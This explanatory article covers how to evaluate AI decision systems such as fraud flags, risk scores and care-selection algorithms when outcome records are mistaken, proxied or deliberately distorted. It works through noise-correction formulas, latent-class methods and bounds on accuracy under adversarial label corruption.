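# Evaluating AI decision systems when outcome data is contested or corrupted

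## Why can the record used to judge an AI system be wrong?

An AI-assisted decision system is software that turns data about a case into a score, prediction or recommendation that a person or institution acts on. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, hospitals to spot patients developing sepsis, benefit agencies to pick claims for investigation, and armies to propose targets. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts consult risk-assessment tools.

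The usual way to judge an AI decision system is to wait, look up what happened, and count how often the output was right. Machine-learning researchers call the outcome data "ground truth". *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the phrase to remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken at ground level instead of readings of a distant image. The phrase makes the data sound more reliable than it often is. Somebody had to decide what to record and how to categorize it, and that person may have missed the event or had reasons to record a different one.

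### Scoring a system against a record

Take an invented benefits agency with 1,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent. Its software flags 170 claims as suspicious.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four standard measures come out of this table, and Google's Machine Learning Crash Course, an online textbook, defines them all in the same way:

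- Accuracy is the share of all claims that the software sorted correctly: (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%.
- Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that it flagged: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that it wrongly flagged: 90 / 900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that were in fact fraudulent: 80 / 170, or about 47%.

Accuracy misleads when one outcome is rare. Software that flagged no claims would classify 900 of 1,000 correctly, one percentage point better than this system. Precision's weakness is that it depends on how common fraud is. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent, precision would drop to about 7% with the same recall and false-positive rate.

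The rows of the table come from the software's logs, which are not in dispute, but the columns come from the record of outcomes, which can be wrong. Suppose that the agency investigates only flagged claims, so the 20 frauds that the software missed are recorded as honest. Recall is now 80 out of 80, and accuracy rises to 91%. The software has not improved, but the agency now has figures that appear to show that no fraud is missed. Or suppose that overworked investigators wrongly clear 30 of the 80 frauds that the software caught. Recall falls to 71% and precision to 29%, though the software has not changed. Statisticians can sometimes recover the true figures, but only if they know how often and where the errors occur.

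### What one wants to know and what the data contains

Even a record without errors may measure the wrong thing. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the target outcome (Y\*), which decision-makers care about, from the recorded outcome, or label (Y), which stands in for it in the data. A court cares about reoffending but has data on re-arrest. A hospital wants to find the patients in greatest need but has their bills, and an employer is interested in job performance but has supervisors' reviews.

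Guerdan and colleagues divide building a system into two steps. Developers first choose how to represent the target with the data they have (measurement), then train a model to predict that representation (prediction). Developers ordinarily test a model by checking its predictions on cases they held back, which tests only the prediction step. They can't test the measurement step this way because they have no values of the target itself (Y\*) to hold back. Developers can easily skip the measurement question. Five of the published methods that Guerdan and colleagues tabulate assume that the recorded outcome equals the target.

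Liu and colleagues recount the case of a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Evaluators checked it for racial bias using the cost of each patient's treatment. It looked fair by this measure because Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. Researchers who evaluated the algorithm against more direct measures of health found significant racial disparities, which the cost data could have hidden even if every bill was correct.

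The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is a real counterpart to the invented benefits agency. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a stand-in for fraud, because fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. This put honest mistakes and deliberate lies under the same label. Coston proposes a partial check that doesn't require data on the true target. It compares how well the algorithm's predictions fit an acceptable stand-in with how well they fit something they should not be tracking, such as race. If they fit both equally well, there is reason to doubt that the algorithm predicts what its makers intended. In an admissions example, the test ruled out that an algorithm was predicting gender but could not rule out that it was predicting race. Passing the test rules out only the wrong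 target that was tested, and there may be others that nobody thought to test.

The Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova and co-authors, is a crude but perhaps useful thought experiment. Evaluators imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, then consider what worries remain. Quite a few remain when the outcome is re-arrest, because a perfect forecast of re-arrest is partly a forecast of where police will patrol.

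The record can be wrong even when experts supply the labels. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, followed managers at a major US hospital as they tried out five AI tools. All five had scored high against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in practice. The labels recorded the experts' verdicts but not how experts deal with uncertainty about them. Some datasets also omit which cases were uncertain. Högberg and colleagues describe a well-known mushroom dataset, drawn from a field guide, whose compiler put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This is a sensible precaution for people deciding what to eat, but the dataset does not preserve which species these were. A model that classifies one of them as edible is therefore marked wrong, even though the guide lists its edibility as unknown.

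### Disputes over fact, definition and attribution

Suppose an army strikes a target that its software proposed. People may disagree about whether a particular man died in the strike, which is a dispute over fact. They may agree that he died but disagree about whether he was a combatant, which is at least partly a dispute over definition. Or they may agree on both points but dispute attribution, meaning whether the software caused his death, since officers working without it might have chosen the same building. People arguing publicly about outcome data tend to confuse these three disputes, even though evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

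Disputes over fact yield to better data, at least in principle. A hospital entry or a second witness can show that a man died.

Records can also differ because they use different definitions, and more investigation does not by itself resolve that. For 2025, the public database of the police in Washington, D.C. listed 126 homicides and the FBI's listed 116. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General (2026), in *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, judged both numbers correct by their own methods. The two systems differ in how they define offences, which date they use and which agencies they include. An assault with pepper spray, for example, may be "simple" under the city's code and "aggravated" under the FBI's rules. Somebody has to pick a rule or publish the count under each. The choice of definitions can greatly change an AI system's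 score. Högberg and colleagues cite a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into 5 and trained a new model, accuracy was 92%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether someone landing a rover needs the distinctions lost in the merger.

It can help to split a vague question into specific ones before anyone answers it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of how to score AI customer-service agents, points out that disagreement among evaluators cannot show which of them is right. For the study, people therefore labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automated verdict. Because an agent can please the customer while breaking company policy, they answered three separate questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed policy, and whether it was right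 to change (or not change) the customer's records. Even so, the labellers disagreed on some part of 62 conversations and had to settle those disagreements in a meeting. The sample was chosen partly by how much evaluators disagreed, so ordinary conversations may be easier to label.

Even a complete record of outcomes does not show what would have happened without a particular policy or AI system, so it cannot establish by itself what that policy or system caused. In August 2025 President Trump put Washington's police under federal control and began a law-enforcement operation in the city. Local officials replied that crime was already falling, according to Fields (2026) in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, for the Associated Press. Even a perfectly accurate count of crimes after August would not show whether the operation or the existing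 trend caused any later decline. The same problem affects the risk-assessment tools that courts use. Liu and colleagues note that these tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, such as changes in what prosecutors do, so the software may account for much or little of a fall in the jail population. Measuring its effect requires a comparison with similar cases where it was not used, preferably chosen at random.

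### Four ways in which records fail

Some errors are accidents. In August 2025 a police supervisor in Washington told the dispatch office to log three calls under a single number, believing they concerned one event. The calls were about three separate burglaries close together. The police corrected the entry after a dispatcher asked for clarification, but the inspector general found no system that would otherwise have caught the error. The department had closed its independent review unit around 2013 and never replaced it. Experts with time to think also make mistakes. *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI-written news, had experts check factual claims and then measured an AI judge against their labels. Fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and the AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such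 claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Under the original labels, all of these cases would count as errors by the AI judge.

Other outcomes never enter the record because nobody can observe them. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan, and a court does not find out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come to trial if released. Careful record-keeping cannot supply these outcomes, because the loan was never made and the defendant was never released.

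Decisions can also change the outcome. A model flags a patient as in danger, doctors treat the patient, the patient recovers, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. In their example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve the patient's health while raising the medical bill, so an evaluator who uses cost as a proxy for need would conclude that the patient got worse.

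Officials can also distort the record deliberately. *How to Lie with Rape Statistics* (Yung, 2014) draws together press investigations which reported that police in Baltimore, New Orleans, Philadelphia and St. Louis removed rape complaints from their official counts. Police declared complaints "unfounded" after little or no investigation, or filed them as lesser offences, creating the false appearance of a fall in crime.

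Deliberate distortion is hard to tell from accident because a misclassified shooting looks the same in a database whether the officer was tired or under orders. Washington is an example. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, draws on interviews with eight police commanders. One described a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander had reported it as an assault with a dangerous weapon, and a superior changed it to endangerment with a firearm, an offence that the city's public crime count leaves out. Mayor Muriel Bowser attacked the committee's motives, methods and timing, according to WTOP's *Bowser slams ‘politically motivated’ House committee report on DC crime data*. The US attorney's office separately found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower. Fields reports that neither investigation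 found grounds for criminal charges, and that the inspector general's report did not indicate fraud or intent. However, the inspector general examined the department's controls and did not set out to determine whether specific incidents were accurately recorded, so the lack of a finding of fraud does not rule fraud out. The commander's testimony is direct evidence of pressure, but it comes through a committee that has a side in the dispute, and it covers only part of the record.

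### Who gains from a distorted record

The inspector general cites a consistent finding from research on policing that people who record crime have an incentive to influence the figures when those figures are used to judge them. The same applies outside policing, and most parties can benefit from distorting the record in either direction.

| Party | Gains if the record understates harm or error | Gains if the record overstates harm or error |
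|---|---|---|
| Operator (police force, hospital, army) | Keeps the system, and its managers keep their reputations | Can ask for more money, or drop a system it never wanted |
| Vendor | Wins and keeps contracts | Benefits when the errors are a rival's, or belong to the manual process its product would replace |
| Oversight body | Protects a political ally, or a system it approved | Damages a political rival, or justifies wider powers for itself |
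| Affected people | Avoid reprisals, stigma or contact with the police | May obtain compensation, or an end to the system |
| Opponent (in war, the other side) | Conceals its losses | Discredits the attacker, for instance by listing dead fighters as civilians |

A party with a motive to distort the record may not act on it, and one that does can shape the record without falsifying any entries. Vendors can choose not to publish evidence about their products. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites an investigation of 18 companies that sell algorithmic hiring assessments, which found only one that had published studies of whether its models were valid. Developers can also choose which results to show. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates the market for AI test scores and includes a scenario in which developers pay to enter several versions of a model and keep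 the best result. In that scenario, developers with larger budgets can enter more versions, and funders mistake the inflated scores for quality.

An evaluator who knows that someone has a motive to misreport still may not know which way to adjust the figures. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) models an offender and an enforcer who chooses how hard to work and what to report. The enforcer under-reports or over-reports crime depending on the conditions, and stronger deterrents against manipulation can increase misreporting. A policy change also affects reported crime differently from actual crime, so the reported figures can overstate or understate the policy's effect.

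## When can true accuracy be recovered from wrong labels?

An evaluator can sometimes work out a system's true recall and false-positive rate from a record full of mistakes. This depends mostly on whether the mistakes are connected to the system's output, and less on how many there are. A clerk who loses three in ten files at random distorts the estimates fairly little. An investigator who looks hard at the people the software flagged, and barely at anyone else, can distort them a great deal, even if the resulting record has fewer errors.

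### Errors unconnected to the system's output

Researchers call label noise class-conditional when the chance of an error depends only on the true outcome. Two numbers then describe the record. The miss rate is the share of true positives that it shows as negative, and the false-entry rate is the share of true negatives that it shows as positive. A fraud that the software flagged is as likely to go missing as one that it overlooked. (People who falsify a record on purpose have no reason to be so even-handed.)

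Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 people are true positives, and that a system has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 true positives and 800 of the 8,000 true negatives, so its accuracy is 88%. Now let the record have a miss rate of 30% and a false-entry rate of 5%. Of the 1,600 true positives that the system flagged, 1,120 appear in the record as positive. So do 40 of the 800 true negatives that it flagged. The evaluator sees only this:

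| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,160 | 1,240 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 640 | 6,960 | 7,600 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

Measured recall is 1,160 / 1,800 (64.4%), the measured false-positive rate is 1,240 / 8,200 (15.1%), and measured accuracy is 81.2%. All three make the system look worse than it is.

The reason is that each column mixes two kinds of people. Of the 1,800 recorded positives, 1,400 are real and 400 (22.2%) are false entries. The system flags 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. Of the 8,200 recorded negatives, 600 (7.3%) are positives that the record missed. So:

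- measured recall = 77.8% × 0.80 + 22.2% × 0.10 = 64.4%
- measured false-positive rate = 92.7% × 0.10 + 7.3% × 0.80 = 15.1%

Each measured rate is a weighted average of the two true rates, so the measured rates are closer together than the true ones. A false-entry rate of 5% makes more than a fifth of the recorded positives wrong, because true negatives outnumber true positives four to one. The missing positives are far more noticeable but have no effect on measured recall. If the record had missed 30% of positives and contained no false entries, it would include 1,120 of the 1,600 positives that the system flagged and 280 of the 400 that it did not. Measured recall would be 1,120 / 1,400, which is still 80%.

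### Working back from known error rates

An evaluator who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. Take the 2,400 flagged people. If n of them are truly positive, the record should show about 0.70 × n real positives plus 0.05 × (2,400 − n) false entries. It shows 1,160, and solving for n gives 1,600. The same sum for the 7,600 people who were not flagged gives 400. Recall is therefore 1,600 / 2,000, or 80%, as it should be. In general:

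true positives in a group = (recorded positives − false-entry rate × group size) / (1 − miss rate − false-entry rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this kind of adjustment. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the correction.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and in this example the false-entry rate matters most. An evaluator who believed it was 3% instead of 5% would calculate a recall of 72.5%. One who believed it was 8% would get 96.8%, and at 9% the formula gives a negative number of actual positives among the people who were not flagged. A wrong guess about the miss rate would leave the recall estimate at exactly 80% but make the estimated false-positive rate wrong. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease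 Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of the medical literature, Walter and Irwig (1988) report that false positives also usually bias estimates of disease prevalence more than missed cases do.

Machine-learning researchers apply the same idea case by case. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave the version now in wide use. A loss is the penalty that a model receives for an output, given the label. They replace the ordinary loss with one that comes out right on average despite the errors. (Stempfel and Ralaivola had proposed such a correction in 2009 for one particular loss.) If the ordinary penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the corrected penalties in the example are:

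| Case | Ordinary penalty | Corrected penalty | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, recorded positive | 0 | −0.462 | 1,160 |
| Flagged, recorded negative | 1 | 1.077 | 1,240 |
| Not flagged, recorded positive | 1 | 1.462 | 640 |
| Not flagged, recorded negative | 0 | −0.077 | 6,960 |

The negative penalties offset the positive ones that correct outputs receive when the record is wrong. When the system correctly flags someone, the penalty has a 70% chance of being −0.462 and a 30% chance of being 1.077, so it averages to zero, as it should for a correct output. Over all 10,000 people, the ordinary penalty averages 18.8%, the error rate implied by the record, while the corrected penalty averages 12%, the true error rate.

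The correction matters for training as well as for scoring. A model trained to match this record as often as possible will flag only people whose true chance of being positive is above about 69%, although a cut-off of 50% minimizes real mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues prove that training with the corrected loss, or with an ordinary loss that is suitably weighted, avoids this error. On artificial data with 40% of the training labels wrong, their methods classified over 88% of cases correctly, judged against the clean labels.

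Dividing by 0.65 in the formula magnifies chance variation in the counts by about half. As the sum of the two error rates approaches 100%, the divisor approaches zero. When the sum reaches 100%, a true positive and a true negative are equally likely to be recorded as positive, so no amount of such data would recover the true accuracy.

### Comparing systems when the error rates are unknown

Often nobody knows the error rates. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that an evaluator can still rank systems, provided the ranking uses the right measure. Subtract the measured false-positive rate from measured recall and the weighted averages above collapse into one multiplication:

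measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of recorded positives that are wrong, and b is the share of recorded negatives that are wrong. These are easily confused with the miss rate and the false-entry rate, which are different quantities. In the example, 1 − 0.222 − 0.073 is 0.705, so the true gap of 0.70 shrinks to 0.49. The factor 1 − a − b does not depend on the system, so every system scored against the same record has its gap shrunk in the same proportion, and the system with the largest measured gap also has the largest true gap.

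The same factor applies to AUC, a common measure for systems that give each case a score. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The factor shrinks the distance from 0.5, so a system with a true AUC of 0.90 would measure 0.78 against this record.

Accuracy, by contrast, can rank systems in the wrong order when the labels are wrong. In the example, software that flagged nobody would be right for 80% of people and the real system for 88%. Measured against the faulty record, however, the software that flagged nobody would score 82.0% and the real system 81.2%. An agency that chose by measured accuracy would reject a useful system for one that never flags anyone. The gap between recall and false-positive rate is zero for software that flags nobody, so it still ranks the real system higher. Menon and colleagues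 show that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only those with equal weights keep this simple relationship to their true values whatever the noise.

The result covers only systems scored on the same record. If two hospitals use identical software, it will look better at the one with more careful records. Equally careful record-keeping doesn't make two places comparable either, because the measured gap also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 people were positive, with the same system and the same miss and false-entry rates. False entries would then make up 78% of the recorded positives, and the measured gap would be 0.15 instead of 0.49. A manager who saw that drop could wrongly conclude that the software had got worse.

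Noise also shrinks the measured differences between systems, so telling two apart takes more data, roughly twice as much in the example. A ranking does not show whether the best system is good enough to use.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

The most direct way to learn a record's error rates is to check some of its entries against a source that is always right, but often no such source exists. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard.

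Menon and colleagues propose getting round this by training a flexible model to predict the recorded outcome and estimating the error rates from its most extreme predictions. If the miss rate is 30%, even someone who is certainly positive has only a 70% chance of being recorded as positive, so the highest predictions should be about 70%. If the false-entry rate is 5%, the lowest should be about 5%. This works only if some people in the data are certain to be positive, given their details, and others are certain to be negative. If even the clearest cases are uncertain, the estimated error rates will be too high because they include that uncertainty.

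Another approach is to collect several imperfect opinions on each case. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answer is unavailable. Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery. The method goes round in a loop:

1. Guess each case's true status, for instance by majority vote.
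2. Work out how often each observer would be wrong if those guesses were right.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Estimating accuracy from opinions alone in this way assumes that observers err independently once the true status is fixed. Two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely make the same one, so agreement beyond what chance would produce must come from the truth. At least three observers are needed. Three observers giving yes-or-no answers can produce eight patterns of response, which gives seven independent proportions for estimating seven unknowns (two error rates per observer, plus how common the condition is). Two observers give only three proportions for five unknowns.

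Walter and Irwig work through a case in which three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lung. All three saw none in 1,513 of the men, and all three saw it in 34. The estimates were:

| | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Miss rate if the majority were always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
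| Reader 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| Reader 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% | 15.8% |

Treating the majority as correct would have made all three readers look much better at finding the condition than the model's estimates do. By the same estimates, a man has about a 27% chance of having the condition if only Reader 1 marked him positive, but about a 6% chance if only Reader 2 did. The estimated miss rates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition.

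Two sources can be enough if they cover two populations. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the disease rates differ. The data then provide six independent proportions from which to estimate six unknowns (four error rates and two disease rates). They applied the method to two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated disease rates of 2.7% in the schools and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. The researchers who ran the sanatorium study had calculated miss rates directly, from 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria, and found 3.0% and 3.3%. These are close to the estimates,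 but the check is not independent, because the same study supplied the sanatorium data. It also can't test the estimated false-positive rates, because all 362 patients had the disease.

If the outcome is more common in one district than in another, an evaluator could use data from both and treat the software's flags as one test and the official record as the other. Requiring the two tests to err independently would then be the same as assuming class-conditional noise.

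### When the sources make the same mistakes

Suppose three registers each list the same 1,400 of 2,000 true cases because all three copy from one hospital. Since the registers agree perfectly, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate each one's miss rate at zero, when it is really 30%, and would count the 600 unlisted cases as true negatives. Nothing in the registers would reveal the mistake. Researchers who estimate war deaths from overlapping lists face the same danger.

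When observers share only some of their errors, the estimates are biased in less obvious ways. Walter and Irwig point out that observers with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, and that a model that assumes independent errors will mistake their agreement for accuracy. It may also overestimate the error rates of an observer who does not share their mistakes. Reader 2 has the highest estimated error rates in the X-ray study and may simply have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the figures would also fit Readers 1 and 3 making the same errors. Hui and Walter's method has the same weakness. When both tests tend to fail on the same people, it generally overestimates the accuracy of both, and its estimate of how common the disease is can be too high or too low. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an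 X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests.

Shared errors are probably the normal case. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, a simulation study, gives two common causes: different tests may measure the same biological marker, and every test may do worse on mild cases. Errors can easily be shared outside medicine too. For example, if a fraud is hidden well enough that the software misses it, the investigator may well miss it too.

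Adding the dependence to the model and estimating it along with everything else can leave more unknowns than the data can determine, so that no unique answer exists, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. A fourth observer provides some spare information for checking whether independence fits, but the check often lacks the power to detect a problem, and a bad fit may have some other cause. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that researchers often cannot tell whether dependence is present at all. Statisticians are still working on this problem. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested models that allow for dependence between pairs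 of tests, using simulated data patterned after four real datasets. For cases where the form of the dependence is unknown, they tried statistical assumptions that keep the extra terms small unless the data support larger ones. Such assumptions can produce an answer where the data alone would not, but the answer then depends partly on the assumptions.

### Errors that depend on the system's output

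The system again has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, but investigators now look closely at everyone it flags and only occasionally at anyone else. The record contains 95% of the actual positives that the system flagged, 20% of those it did not flag, and no false entries.

That makes 1,520 recorded positives among the flagged and 80 among the rest. Measured recall is 1,520 / 1,600, or 95%, and measured accuracy is 90.4%, against a true 88%. This record is better than the earlier one by any ordinary standard, since it misses 20% of all positives instead of 30% and has no false entries. But its errors make the system look better than it is, because they are concentrated among the people the system overlooked.

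The standard correction makes matters worse. Suppose the evaluator knows that the record misses 20% of positives overall and contains no false entries. Putting those figures into the formula leaves recall at 95%, raises estimated accuracy from 90.4% to 94%, and lowers the estimated false-positive rate from 10.5% to 6.3%, when the true rate is 10%. The estimates of accuracy and the false-positive rate are now further from the truth, even though the error rates are correct and the formula is valid. This happens because the 20% miss rate is an average of 5% among flagged positives and 80% among the others, and is wrong for both groups.

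Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two systems. If a rival finds 90% of the positives that the current system flags and 90% of those it misses, the rival's true recall is 90%, compared with the current system's 80%. But when both are scored against the record that the current system helped to create, the rival's recall is 90% and the current system's is 95%. Any organisation that tests a replacement on data collected while the old system was directing investigations runs this risk.

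The algorithm that used patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their needs had labels whose error rates differed with the decision. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) compared cost with a more direct measure of need, separately for patients enrolled in a special care programme and those not enrolled. Among unenrolled patients, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those without it and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%, probably because they get closer supervision, which costs money however ill they are. The error rates for all patients together were 37% and 38%, almost the same as for unenrolled patients, so a single correction would have been badly wrong for enrolled patients.

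Guerdan and colleagues propose correcting each group with its own error rates and reweighting the data to account for differences between enrolled patients and the rest. In their experiments on partly simulated data from health care and employment, models that corrected for only measurement errors or only treatment effects remained seriously unreliable. Their method assumes that the data include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, which will often be false when doctors or judges know things that aren't recorded.

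Evaluators can also create errors of this kind while trying to fix a record, if they re-examine only the cases where the system and the record disagree. Mistakes are easiest to find there, and the fact-checkers in the *NewsBench* study did something similar when they reviewed claims that experts had marked true and the AI judge had marked false. This method is useful for finding bad labels, but it distorts the score. In the original example, with its 30% miss rate and 5% false-entry rate, perfect re-examination of every disagreement would raise measured recall from 64.4% to 85.4%, well past the true 80%. Measured accuracy would be 89.6%. The 160 cases where the system and the record are both wrong would still count as successes. Checking a random selection of cases, including ones where the two agree, avoids this problem.

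### More information can make predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that giving a model more information can make its predictions worse when the label is a biased stand-in for the target, although developers usually assume the model can learn to ignore whatever does not help. For example, suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. The person is therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will raise this person's score if the neighbourhood is included as an input, when it should lower it.

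Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule that a model should leave out a piece of information if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, it goes up with the recorded outcome and down with the true one, or the reverse. Their proof requires the prediction to depend linearly on that information. When the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise unrelated to the person's characteristics, the usual advice holds and more information generally helps.

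They tested this on data from the kind of algorithm that selects patients for extra care, using a synthetic copy to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 pieces of information to predict future medical costs. The other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race and age. The researchers then took the patients each model ranked highest and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

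A similar test on 25,918 felony arrests is less conclusive, because nobody knows who actually reoffended. The researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and hurt when they assumed that those people were more likely to reoffend by a large enough margin. So applying the rule requires a judgement about actual reoffending, which the data do not record. Comparing the two models on held-out arrests would not help with that judgement, because the model that includes the neighbourhood tends to score better whichever assumption is right.

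### Testing for the wrong target

When evaluators can't estimate error rates, they can still use Coston's test to look for signs that a model is tracking something it shouldn't. The test rescales the model's scores separately for each outcome before comparing acceptable outcomes with unacceptable ones. The comparison then reflects the information in the scores and isn't distorted by, for example, the model having been trained on an outcome with a different average.

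In the law-school example, the acceptable stand-ins were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. After rescaling, the model predicted race better than any of the three stand-ins for 91% of applicants. A second model, trained to make race hard to recover from its scores, also failed the test. Coston also tried the test on COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. The test did not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25. The comparison with race fell just short of the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 where 0.025 was needed. Coston treats failures like these as inconclusive, since a small sample can also cause them.

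Another reason for caution about the law-school result is that 93% of people in that dataset were recorded as white. A model with no information about race could give everyone a 93% chance of being white and have a small error for 93% of them. The study split first-year grades at the median, so they are much harder to predict from an average. Race's advantage in this test remains after rescaling and may explain why the model trained to hide race also failed. The original model clearly carries information about race, since its AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict. But the test partly measures how lopsided each outcome is. A fairer comparison would measure how much the model's scores improve on guessing the average for each outcome.

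## What can be known if someone corrupts the labels on purpose?

Corrections for accidental errors work when the mistakes follow a stable pattern, but someone who wants a system to pass or fail its evaluation can put the errors wherever they help most. An evaluator can still learn something from the labels, but only by assuming a limit on how many that person changed or by checking some of the outcomes independently.

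### What the corrupter can see and change

Researchers have defined corrupters of different strengths. The definitions below come from *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026). In them, ε (epsilon) is the share of the data that the corrupter can affect.

| Model | Who picks the affected records? | What can the corrupter do? |
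|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Chance | Add forged records without having seen the genuine ones |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Replace the whole record, knowing the earlier ones |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Change only the label, knowing the earlier ones |
| Strong contamination, or "nasty noise" | The corrupter, after seeing all the data | Replace any records, up to a share ε |

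An organisation that runs a system and also keeps its outcome data has the powers in the last row. A police superior who reads reports and downgrades selected shootings has them too.

A corrupter can do much more damage by choosing which cases to corrupt. When chance picks the cases and the corrupter can change only their labels, most labels for any given kind of case stay correct. Diochnos shows that a model can then learn the right rule from enough data, even if the corrupter can change nearly half the labels, provided that one of the rules it can learn is exactly right. A corrupter who chooses the cases can concentrate on one kind, so that wrong labels outnumber correct ones there.

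### Why accuracy is uncertain by ε either way

Suppose a system's outputs match the recorded yes-or-no outcomes in 90% of cases, and someone may have altered up to 5% of the labels, choosing which ones.

1. Altering a label turns a match into a mismatch, or a mismatch into a match. Each altered label therefore changes the number of matches by exactly one.
2. At most 5% of the labels changed, so true accuracy is within 5 points of measured accuracy. It lies between 85% and 95%.
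3. Both ends are possible. The corrupter may have turned mismatches into matches in 5% of cases, which makes true accuracy 85%, or done the reverse, which makes it 95%. The evaluator holds the same record either way, so no analysis of that record can tell the two apart.

The range stays 10 points wide however many cases the record contains, as long as the same share of them can be altered. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proved the general result for the probability of any event, with the range cut off at 0% and 100%.

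They also showed how much the range narrows if the errors occur independently of the truth. The 95% of records left untouched then have the same accuracy as the whole set. Matches among them make up between 85% and 90% of all cases, so true accuracy is between 85/95 and 90/95, or 89.5% to 94.7%, a range about half as wide as before. To use the narrower range, an evaluator needs a reason to believe that nobody chose which records to corrupt.

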